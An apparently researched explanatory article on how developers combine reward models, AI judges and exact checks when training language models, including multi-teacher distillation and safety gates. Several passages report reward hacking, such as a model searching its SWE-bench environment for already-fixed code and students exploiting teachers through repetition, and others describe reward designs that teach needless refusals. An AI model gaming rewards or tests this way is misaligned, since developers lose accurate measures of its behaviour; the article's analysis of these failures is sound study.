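2. It ran RL with the accuracy reward plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.
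3. It sampled about 600,000 reasoning responses from the resulting model for another round of SFT, along with about 200,000 examples of other tasks. Where rules couldn't verify a response, the company's earlier model DeepSeek-V3 acted as the judge.
4. It ran RL again, with exact checks for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The last stage of R1's training took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the learned reward models. R1 shows that exact checks can provide most of the training signal for tasks with checkable answers, but DeepSeek still needed other signals to make the model pleasant to use.

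### Recipes since December 2025

Olmo 3's developers, Ettinger and colleagues, obtained preference data without asking anyone to compare responses. They used a method they call delta learning, in which the chosen response in each DPO pair comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered scores on every evaluation, whereas DPO on the pairs raised performance, so the useful information came from the difference between the two responses. The developers also tested whether DPO before RL helped. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 steps of RL, starting from the DPO model gave better results overall than starting from the SFT model. The starting model may not explain all of the difference, because each run used problems filtered to suit its own starting point.

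*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training several specialists, each a copy of the same base model trained with RL in one domain. The six domains included mathematics, programming and agentic search. (In an agentic task, the model takes many steps with tools such as a browser.) The specialists generated training data for the final model, which performed slightly worse than they did until further RL closed the gap. DeepSeek mixed all the tasks in this last stage because training on them one after another can make a model worse at earlier ones. For reasoning and agentic tasks, DeepSeek combined a rule-based check of the outcome with a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. For general tasks, an AI judge scored responses using a separate rubric for each prompt.

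An AI model also wrote some of DeepSeek's exact checks. For general agentic tasks, an AI agent invented each task, solved it and wrote the program that verified the solution. If the solution failed, the agent revised the solution or the program until it passed, so both could contain the same misreading of the task. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which removes impossible tasks but not those with a faulty verification program.

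Even a sound test can reward cheating if the model can find the answer in its environment. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software bugs, and its official environments contained later versions of the code with the bugs already fixed. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports that another model increasingly tried to look up these versions during RL. Xiaomi repaired its own training environments and says its model showed no such hacking. It measured attempts by searching rollouts for specific commands, so it could have missed other ways of cheating. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes deleting the later versions and blocking commands that could download them again.

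Developers disagree about whether to train on all tasks together. *GLM-5* (2026) describes separate stages of RL for reasoning, agentic tasks and conversation, then a final stage meant to restore abilities lost during the earlier ones. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA says that training on everything at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than its earlier training in stages. It cites benchmark scores that rose steadily during mixed training, but these are weak evidence about reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixed stage followed by separate RL for software engineering, whose rollouts were too slow to mix in, and then RL from human feedback. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept the mixed stage but found that, as it added tasks, each domain supplied too few examples per batch, so it also trained more than ten specialist models.

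These specialists learned from different signals. The software engineering specialist got a pass or fail from hidden tests. For safety, a program checked whether the model had followed a malicious instruction, hidden in a document, to make a tool call. The specialist in instructions and factuality learned from scores given by programs and AI judges, with a reward for declining to answer when uncertain. NVIDIA added conversational preference training to stop this specialist from overfitting to its tests.

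Conversation was harder to score. NVIDIA observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited the reward model, particularly when it was smaller than the policy. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number. Instead, it had the model being trained grade responses against rubrics, and trained it to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this gives highly robust scores and needs little human annotation. A capable model may well be a better judge than a small reward model, but when it grades its own responses, a misconception can affect both the answer and the grade.

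Errors can also spread between models and companies. NVIDIA's SFT data included responses from DeepSeek, MiniMax, GLM and OpenAI models, and an OpenAI model checked the correctness of DeepSeek's maths solutions. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a smaller NVIDIA model trained with Nemotron 3 Ultra's reward model, so a quirk of that reward model could appear in both models.

The main recipes compare as follows:

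| Recipe | Preferences, reward models and AI judges | Exact checks | How the parts fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Helpfulness and safety reward models, as filter and reward | None | SFT, then RL |
| Llama 3 | Reward model as filter; human preferences for DPO | Code tests as filter | Six rounds of SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | Preference pairs for DPO | Reward in RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reward models in the last 400 steps | Reward in both RL stages | SFT and RL, twice |
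| Olmo 3 | Stronger and weaker models' responses for DPO | Reward in RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | AI judge with rubrics for general tasks | Reward for reasoning and agentic tasks | Specialists write data, then mixed RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AI judge with rubrics for helpfulness and safety | Reward for maths and code | SFT, specialists, distillation |
| GLM-5 | General RL for conversation | RL for reasoning and agentic tasks | SFT, RL in stages, distillation |
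| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Reward model for chat; AI judges for some instructions | Reward for code, tool use and safety | SFT, mixed RL, specialists, two rounds of distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy judges with rubrics | Reward for easily checked tasks | SFT and RL of specialists, distillation |

In Xiaomi's latest recipe, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), AI agents grade groups of responses to long tasks. Xiaomi says this gives more accurate rewards and leads to shorter solutions.

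### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from text that it writes itself. Xiaomi proposed a version with many teachers for MiMo-V2-Flash, and the method has spread quickly among companies that publish their recipes. It works like this:

1. The developer trains a general model by SFT and sometimes RL. This is the student.
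2. It trains a specialist for each domain with whatever reward suits that domain. Specialists often start as copies of the student.
3. The student writes a response to a prompt, say a coding problem.
4. The coding specialist reads the response and calculates how probable it would have made each token, given the text before it.
5. An update makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave it a lower one.

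The score for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If the student gave it 0.6 and the teacher 0.06, the score is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$. A unit test supplies one number for a whole program, whereas the teacher supplies one for every token, so the student learns faster from each rollout.

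Developers differ on whether to include outcome rewards and on which token probabilities to compare. By default, Xiaomi adds a multiple of the ordinary outcome reward to the score. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists with outcome rewards turned off, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes training the student only to match the teacher. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the token the student chose gave noisy updates. NVIDIA tried similar comparisons and got worse results on some agentic benchmarks. It suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities is unreliable on text unlike its own.

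The results depend a good deal on the task. All the scores below are the developers' own:

| Model | Benchmark | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | HMMT, competition maths | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp, difficult web searches | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
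| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GDPval, professional office work | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The teacher for creative writing was an earlier checkpoint of the student. Xiaomi's results for web searches and creative writing contradict its claim that the merge preserves the best teacher's performance in all domains.

NVIDIA attributes the weak transfer on Humanity's Last Exam to the fact that a teacher can only score text the student generates. If the student almost never produces a certain line of reasoning, the teacher has almost no chance to reward it. Teachers trained on very different data cause a related problem, because the student's text is unfamiliar to them and they score it less accurately. A short round of SFT on the teachers' data before the merge raised the final score on office work from 35.3 to 46.7, but made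 almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

It's unclear whether this method is worth the effort. One alternative is to average the specialists' weights. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) rejects averaging because improving one domain often harms another. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) calls the gains from averaging unreliable for large language models and uses it only to prepare for distillation. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which averaging recovered most of the gains, and well-tuned distillation on fixed data did as well as on-policy distillation.

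### Whether the merge contains a flawed reward

Suppose that one specialist learned from a reward with a flaw, such as a liking for hedged answers. If RL fully optimised the specialist, it follows the exact solution given earlier, $\pi_T \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. Putting this into the distillation objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \log Z(x)$$

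The last term doesn't depend on the student, and the rest of the right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the ordinary RL objective with the specialist's reward. Imitating the specialist therefore has the same optimum as training directly on the flawed reward, and the student learns to hedge as much as the specialist does. Real specialists stop short of the optimum and pass on a weaker version of the flaw, but the student still gets its best score by copying the specialist exactly, including its flaw.

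Sending each prompt to a single teacher offers little more protection than mixed RL against habits crossing between domains. In mixed RL, a coding reward already scores only coding problems, and both methods train one set of weights to serve every domain. NVIDIA found that its merged model beat the command-line specialist on data science tasks, and it suspects that skills from office work had carried over. Bad habits could presumably carry over as well. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists conflicts between domain behaviours among the problems developers still have to resolve.

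The merge does help by stopping the search for new loopholes in the original reward. Each finished specialist's weights are fixed, and the faulty scorer isn't used to train the student unless the developer adds outcome rewards. The developer can also test each specialist separately and retrain a bad one without repeating the whole run, but this only works if the developer notices the flaw before merging.

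NVIDIA's explanation for the weak results on Humanity's Last Exam implies that a trick the student would almost never try should transfer poorly, just as unfamiliar reasoning does. However, SFT on the specialist's responses could teach the student the trick first, and repeated merging could spread it further. NVIDIA trained some of its second-round teachers from the first merged model, so those teachers started with any flaw that survived the first merge.

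The teacher is also a new scorer, and *Mismatch Matters* (2026) shows that a student can exploit it by repeating itself. After enough repetitions, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so the two models agree and the score improves. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63 without improving the reasoning. This flaw comes from the merge and can appear even when every specialist learned from a perfect reward.

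*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) proposes checking the teacher's scores against the outcome. If the scores favour a response that turns out to be wrong, or discourage one that turns out to be right, the method drops that response from training. This should catch many of the teacher's mistakes. It can't catch flaws in the outcome check itself, and a teacher trained with the same check will agree with it on the responses it gets wrong. An independent check would do better, but the developer would need one for every domain, including those where it used an AI judge because no exact check existed.

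### What the reports leave out

The recipes above come mostly from companies that give away their models. Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the training method, citing competition and safety. The system cards that such laboratories publish with new models mainly cover test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may therefore train their models differently from DeepSeek and NVIDIA.

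Even detailed reports usually describe what a developer did without testing alternatives. DeepSeek-V4 differs from V3.2 in its base model, its reward model and its method of combining specialists, so readers can't tell from its better scores which change helped. Olmo 3's comparison of starting points for RL and NVIDIA's test of SFT before merging are exceptions. NVIDIA also lists variants that failed and says it lacked the time to test two obvious alternatives, including giving the student and all the teachers the same SFT stage.

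The benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. NVIDIA trained its office-work specialist on tasks chosen for their similarity to GDPval, so the large gain on GDPval partly reflects practice at that kind of task. On a tool-use benchmark that awards credit only above a threshold, further RL kept improving Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's partial scores but not its official result. Its developers leave open whether longer training would have improved the official result.

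## How several scores are combined into one reward

An RL update needs one reward for each rollout. A developer who scores a response with a reward model, an AI judge and an exact check therefore needs a rule for combining the three scores. The choice of rule can change which responses get higher rewards, even with the same scorers.

### What goes wrong in a plain sum

The simplest rule is to add the scores, but scorers use different scales. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3, while an AI judge's scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two are uncorrelated, the reward model accounts for $9/(9+0.04) \approx 99.6\%$ of the variance in the total, so the judge has little effect on it. Fixed weights can correct this on average, but the spread of each scorer's scores also changes from prompt to prompt, so weights that suit one prompt may not suit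 the next.

Some developers therefore standardise each score within the group of rollouts for a prompt. *JudgePanel* (2026), which describes training an AI judge with several rewards, uses a method called GDPO:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \operatorname{mean}(R_k)}{\operatorname{std}(R_k)}, \qquad A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

Here $R_k$ is a rollout's score on reward $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Standardising gives every reward the same spread, but it also inflates trivial differences. For example, a group might contain four answers to a maths problem, only one of them correct, and a style judge might give 0.82 to one wrong answer and 0.80 to the other three answers. After standardising, the correct answer gets 1.73 for correctness and −0.58 for style, while the wrong answer with the higher style score gets −0.58 for correctness and 1.73 for style. With equal weights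 the two answers tie, because a 0.02-point difference in style counts as much as the difference between a correct and a wrong answer.

Scores on the same scale can still offset one another, as in this constructed example:

| Response | Reward model (weight 0.5) | Rubric (weight 0.3) | Safety (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unsafe | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B, safe | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

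The unsafe response, A, gets a reward 0.01 higher than B. If the starting model produced both equally often, a policy fully optimised with $\beta = 0.02$ would produce A $e^{0.01/0.02} \approx 1.65$ times as often as B. If a gate gives every unsafe response a reward of 0, B gets the higher reward and the policy almost never produces A.

Raising the safety weight to about 0.21 would also fix this example, if the other two weights keep their ratio. But the safety weight must exceed 0.5 to ensure that a safe response with zeros on the other scores beats an unsafe one with full marks on them. This threshold applies only if the other scores stay between 0 and 1. Raw scores from a reward model have no upper limit, so no fixed weight can guarantee that a safe response outranks an unsafe one.

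Training also tends to favour whichever reward is easiest to earn. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to fixed weights, which can give very different sets of scores the same total. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short solution, and its long solutions are correct 40% of the time and its short ones 10%. Long solutions then average 0.4 points and short ones 1.1, so training shifts the model towards short solutions, which raises its reward but cuts its accuracy from 40% to 10%. If the point for brevity were given only when the answer was correct, short solutions would average 0.2 points and training would favour long ones.

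Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a simplified version of GRPO ends up favouring the secondary reward, wherever training starts, when that reward is the more reliable one to earn. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with rewards for correctness and brevity. When they added the two rewards together, the model solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. With their own method, TAG, it solved 58.1%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Normalising the rewards to the same scale before adding them also led to substantial losses in their experiments.

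### The scores behind MAI-Thinking-1

For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI trained three specialist models: one for science, maths and competitive programming; one for agentic coding and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. The third model learned from the widest mixture of scores because helpfulness and safety are the hardest to check exactly.

Microsoft AI trained its reward model only on human preferences. Annotators from several vendors scored each response from 1 to 5, and the model was trained to take several responses together and output their scores in order. Having the alternatives in the input helps the model apply the scale consistently, but every score after the first is noisier. Microsoft AI therefore runs the model once for each response, rotating the order so that each response comes first once, and keeps only the first score from each run. With three responses, the orders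 are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2).

The reward is the probability that the model gives a response a 5. A response certain to be rated 4 therefore gets a reward of 0, while one with a 30% chance of a 5 and a 70% chance of a 1 gets 0.3, even though its average rating is lower. Microsoft AI chose this reward because it gave a more stable training signal than the alternatives the company considered.

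No AI judge supplied the training labels, so the reward model can't learn a judge's errors from them. But it starts from a later version of MAI-Base-1, the base model that Microsoft AI trained into MAI-Thinking-1, so the policy and its reward model may still make some of the same mistakes.

AI judges, usually with rubrics, let Microsoft AI adjust the reward without collecting new preferences. But rubrics tend to encourage longer responses with more formatting, so the company works out a range of acceptable lengths for each prompt in advance and penalises responses outside it. Unlike a penalty on every extra word, this doesn't reward making an answer even shorter once it is within the range. Other exact checks cover instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". Microsoft AI found these checks less prone to reward hacking than its other rewards.

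For honesty, a judge compares each response with a reference answer that Microsoft AI prepared beforehand using search. Confident correct answers earn the most, hesitant correct ones earn less, declining to answer is neutral, and confident errors receive the largest penalty. The sizes of these rewards and penalties determine how sure a model must be before answering improves its expected reward. For example, if a confident correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a confident error lost 3, a model choosing only between answering confidently and declining would maximise its reward by answering when it was at least 75% sure. If an error lost 1 point, the threshold would be 50%.

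Microsoft AI's style judges score each response 0, 1 or 2, for major, minor or no problems. The company found this coarse scale harder to exploit than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt. The style score counts only after a response has satisfied the exact checks and the safety rules.

### Priority order and the safety gate

Microsoft AI combines these scores by one of two rules, depending on the prompt. One rule is lexicographic ordering, where a lower-priority reward counts only when all rollouts in a group tie on the higher-priority one. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first is the same.

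The company applies this rule when training models to follow instructions. The primary reward comes from exact checks and from an AI judge's yes-or-no answers on each rubric item, averaged over several passes. The reward model's score for general quality is secondary. For example, if three of four responses stay within a word limit, only the word limit affects the update, but if all four do, the reward model's scores determine the update.

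The responses also tie if all four exceed the word limit. Under the rule as Microsoft AI describes it, the reward model's scores would then break the tie, and training would reinforce the best-written response even though it is too long. The company limits this risk by keeping only instruction prompts that are difficult but solvable for its model.

Ties may be rare in large groups. If each rollout independently has a 95% chance of passing, 16 rollouts all pass 44% of the time. Microsoft AI's system typically generates 128 rollouts for a full attempt at a problem, though it may use smaller groups here. All 128 would pass only 0.14% of the time, so general quality would get almost no training signal. Averaging the judge's verdicts makes ties even rarer, because equally good responses may score 0.9 and 0.8 by chance. Training would then reinforce chance differences in the primary reward and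 ignore a real difference in the secondary one.

Microsoft AI uses the other rule, a gate, for safety. AI judges assess whether a response complies with company policy, whether it helps or refuses as much as it should, and whether its tone is suitable. A response that breaks policy gets the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. Any other response gets a weighted average of the judges' scores and the reward model's score.

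Microsoft AI supports this rule with an audit of training rollouts, in which the reward model gave 87.8% of the responses that broke policy a score of 3 or more. A graded safety score also correlated only weakly with the pass-or-fail policy verdict (Pearson 0.293, Spearman 0.344).

The 87.8% of policy-breaking responses that scored 3 or more is hard to interpret without the matching figure for compliant responses. If compliant responses reached 3 equally often, the threshold would not help separate safe responses from unsafe ones, and if nearly all of them did, it would help only a little. The reward in training is the probability of a 5, so a response that scores 3 may receive very little reward. An AI judge decided which responses broke policy, so the audit compares two scorers that can both be wrong. Still, annotators may prefer a well-written answer that the policy forbids, so a reward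 model trained on their choices is poor protection against such answers.

The gate fails when its judge is wrong. If the safety judge wrongly passes A, A's safety score becomes 1 and its total rises from 0.75 to 0.95, above B's 0.74. If the judge correctly rejects A but also wrongly rejects B, a bland refusal with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1 earns a higher reward than both, with a total of 0.39. Repeated errors of this kind teach the model to refuse reasonable requests. Microsoft AI penalises needless refusals, but the weighted average that includes this penalty applies only to responses that pass the gate, so it can't raise B's reward. The company states that its rules ensure that high-priority objectives are never traded away, but they ensure this only for the judge's score, which may differ from real safety.

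A strict gate also gives the same reward to a near miss and a complete failure, and if every rollout fails, the group offers nothing to learn from. *CONCUR* (2026) uses a softer gate. Let $p$ be the score for the main task and $s$ a secondary score, both between 0 and 1. The secondary reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases}\min(s, p) & \text{if } p < \tfrac{1}{2}\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

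A length score of 0.9 counts as only 0.4 if a program passes 40% of its unit tests, but it counts in full if the program passes 50%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) instead shrinks the reward using a smoothed geometric mean of essential scores, such as factual consistency. One very poor score therefore lowers the reward far more than it would in a sum. For example, without the smoothing, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a geometric mean of 0.20, but an ordinary average of 0.60.

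Conditional rules can reverse the intended priorities if the designer doesn't check every case. *EvoIdeator* (2026) grades scientific ideas on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, all nine criteria count, which provides more signal early in training. Under the published formula, an idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. Meeting a fourth primary criterion lowers its reward to 4, and an idea that meets all nine criteria earns only 5.

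### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A sum can also respect priorities if the developer chooses its weights to produce the right ranking. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI tried this. They divided a safety policy into simple propositions, such as whether a response apologises briefly or criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and these probabilities supplied the features $\phi_i$ in the reward:

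$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four responses of known quality for each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. For every pair of better and worse responses, they minimised

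$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

This loss is zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Because the total includes the reward model's score, fitting adjusts the rules' weights to correct the reward model where it misranks the examples. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

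They compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and with one trained on additional human safety preferences:

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Responses without forbidden content on unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

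People judged the results in the first two columns. For the last, the researchers ran Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, on responses to prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The rule-based model made far fewer needless refusals than the model trained on human safety data, but it produced more forbidden content. Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model because it has the best combined score, 97.1 against 91.7 for the model trained on human safety data. That score gives equal weight to safety and to answering safe requests, so a developer more worried about dangerous answers could reasonably choose the model trained on human safety data. Only 70 prompts in the human evaluation called for a firm refusal.

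The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers fixed the problem by adding more low-ranked refusals. A rule that penalises refusing a safe request avoids it, because the rule applies directly to the response and the reward model doesn't have to infer from examples that such refusals are bad.

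Rule-based rewards depend heavily on the grader. The smallest grader was right about 44% of the time on average and the largest 94%, and smaller graders led to more needless refusals. Weights set by hand also caused more needless refusals than fitted weights, though they sometimes made the model safer. However, fitted weights produce the right ranking only on responses like the synthetic ones used to fit them. If RL leads the policy to a new kind of response, the reward model may overrate it by more than the rules subtract.

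### Meta's mixture of judges

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, describe a stricter method that Meta calls constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO). Developers sort prompts by task and give each task its own reward model and judges. For maths, a program compares the final answer with the known one. In general chat, AI judges look for needless refusals and, where reference facts exist, factual errors. The reward for a response $y$ is

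$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if every judge passes } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt. The upper expression estimates the probability that a rater would prefer $y$ to the baseline. It always lies between 0 and 1, so one enormous raw score can't dominate an update.

Meta tested three versions of CGPO with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One used a policy gradient, another used DPO on newly generated pairs, and the third fine-tuned the model on its best acceptable responses. All three started from the same model and used the same reward models and judges. The PPO baseline used a single reward model trained on all the preference data.

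| Model | MBPP coding, no examples | MBPP coding, four examples | Safety violations | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51% | 57% | 3% | 16% |
| PPO | 0.2% | 62% | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO, policy gradient | 63% | 62% | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO, best responses | 57% | 58% | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO, DPO | 51% | 55% | 1% | 24% |

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse on the coding test to reward hacking. But with four worked examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored 62%, higher than before training. It could evidently still program, and may have started presenting its code in a form the test couldn't use.

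Because CGPO differs from the PPO baseline in several ways, the table doesn't show what prevented the collapse. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers reran the policy-gradient version of CGPO without its judges. Its performance on coding prompts without examples fell sharply after 180 steps, much as PPO's had, so the judges were essential, at least for coding.

The safety results depended heavily on the training algorithm. With the same judges, violations ranged from 1% to 5% and needless refusals from 4% to 24%. The policy-gradient version had the highest violation rate in the table, even though a safety judge could reduce its reward to zero. This kind of gate controls the reward for each judged response, but other training choices also affect how often the finished model breaks the rule.

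CGPO also takes more work to set up. The developer must know each reward model's weaknesses and build a judge for each weakness, so weaknesses the developer doesn't know about have no judge. If no response to a prompt passes the judges, the DPO version skips the prompt, and the best-response version does too unless a prepared baseline passes. In both versions, the model therefore learns little from the hardest prompts.

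### Transforming scores before adding them

Another approach changes each score so that strength in one quality makes up less for weakness in another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count a response as good on some quality if a rater would prefer it to a reference response. They replace the raw reward $r_i$ with the logarithm of the probability of this, and add the results:

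$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so if the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their total raw Bradley–Terry rewards relative to the reference are $2.20 + 2.20$ and $-0.20 + 4.60$. Both come to about 4.4, so a plain sum scores them about equally. The transformed rewards correspond to joint probabilities of 0.81 and 0.45, which clearly favour the balanced response.

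The transformation also gives little extra reward for raising an already high score. With a KL coefficient of 1, an increase from 99% to 99.9% makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. Training therefore pushes the policy less toward extremely high scores, where a reward model is often least reliable.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared their method with the best of nine weightings of a plain sum. At every level of divergence from the starting model, their method produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both qualities. When they tested each quality separately, the method also reduced two habits that the raw rewards encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. A larger model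 that was not used in this training judged the main comparison. But it had been trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may have missed biases that came from those preferences.

The method needs a suitable reference for every prompt. The researchers used stock refusals for harmlessness, and for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses per prompt to train models that predict the reference score. Neither subtracting the reference score nor taking the log-sigmoid helped on its own. The assumption of independence may also fail, for example if a judge considers a refusal both safer and less helpful for the same reason.

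Ranking responses by the joint probability that they are helpful and harmless does not exclude those that are likely to be harmful. A response that is certain to count as helpful but has only a 30% chance of counting as harmless has a joint probability of 0.30, so it ranks above a response with a 50% chance of each, which has a joint probability of 0.25. A developer who requires harmlessness would still need a separate check.

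### Merging MAI-Thinking-1's specialists

Training specialists separately avoids some of these problems, because the developer never has to score a unit test for code on the same scale as a judgement of tone. Microsoft AI merged its three specialists by SFT on their responses, rather than by weight averaging or on-policy distillation. It kept several correct responses per problem from the two technical specialists. For the helpfulness and safety specialist, AI judges and simple rules also filtered out responses with poor style or structure or known defects.

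The company still had to decide how much each domain should count, but now through the amount of data:

| Specialist | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, maths and competitive coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Technical responses are much longer than helpfulness and safety responses, so helpfulness and safety data make up a far smaller share of the tokens than of the examples. Microsoft AI adjusted the data mixture using public and internal benchmarks and human evaluations. It found that the share of examples mattered, and that the small share of tokens didn't harm helpfulness or safety in practice.

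A short final round of RL then improved safety, style and the handling of borderline requests. Its recipe was based on the one used for the helpfulness and safety specialist. The company kept some technical problems in the training mix and allowed long responses, because reasoning on complex tasks otherwise slowly got worse. The merged model therefore trained directly on much the same combined reward as that specialist, which created another opportunity for it to learn to exploit any remaining loophole.

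Developers can also apply priorities during the merge. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) describes a method that checks each of the student's responses against a list of objectives in order of importance. The specialist for the first unmet objective supplies the correction, and the method removes any part of it that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist. Training for conciseness, for example, shouldn't make answers less correct. On maths benchmarks, choosing specialists in this order worked better than choosing them at random. But the method relies on a gate to decide which objective is unmet. If the gate mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, the student may learn from the conciseness specialist to give the same wrong answer in fewer words.

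## How developers weigh test results before release

People weigh the test results before release, whereas during training a formula combines several scores into one reward. Developers seldom publish a rule for how they weigh the results. A bad result can block the release or lead to more training or tighter safeguards. Sometimes the developer notes the result and releases the model anyway, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it launched an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

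### How benchmarks and people ranked MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI describes five kinds of test for MAI-Thinking-1, but no score on any of them that would have blocked the release:

| Test | Who or what judged the responses | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Mostly exact checks and rubrics | Recorded |
| Human side-by-side comparisons | Raters from Surge AI, a data-labelling company | Recorded |
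| Internal safety evaluation | AI judges | Recorded |
| Internal red teaming | Safety researchers and hired annotators | More safety training |
| Independent red teaming | Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside vendors | More safety training |

The company compared MAI-Thinking-1 most fully with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 18 public benchmarks with scores for both models, MAI-Thinking-1 scored higher on 5, the same on 3 and lower on 10. It scored 97.0 to Sonnet's 95.6 on AIME 2025, a maths competition, but 46.0 to Sonnet's 59.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Some public benchmarks contain faulty questions, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one model is better.

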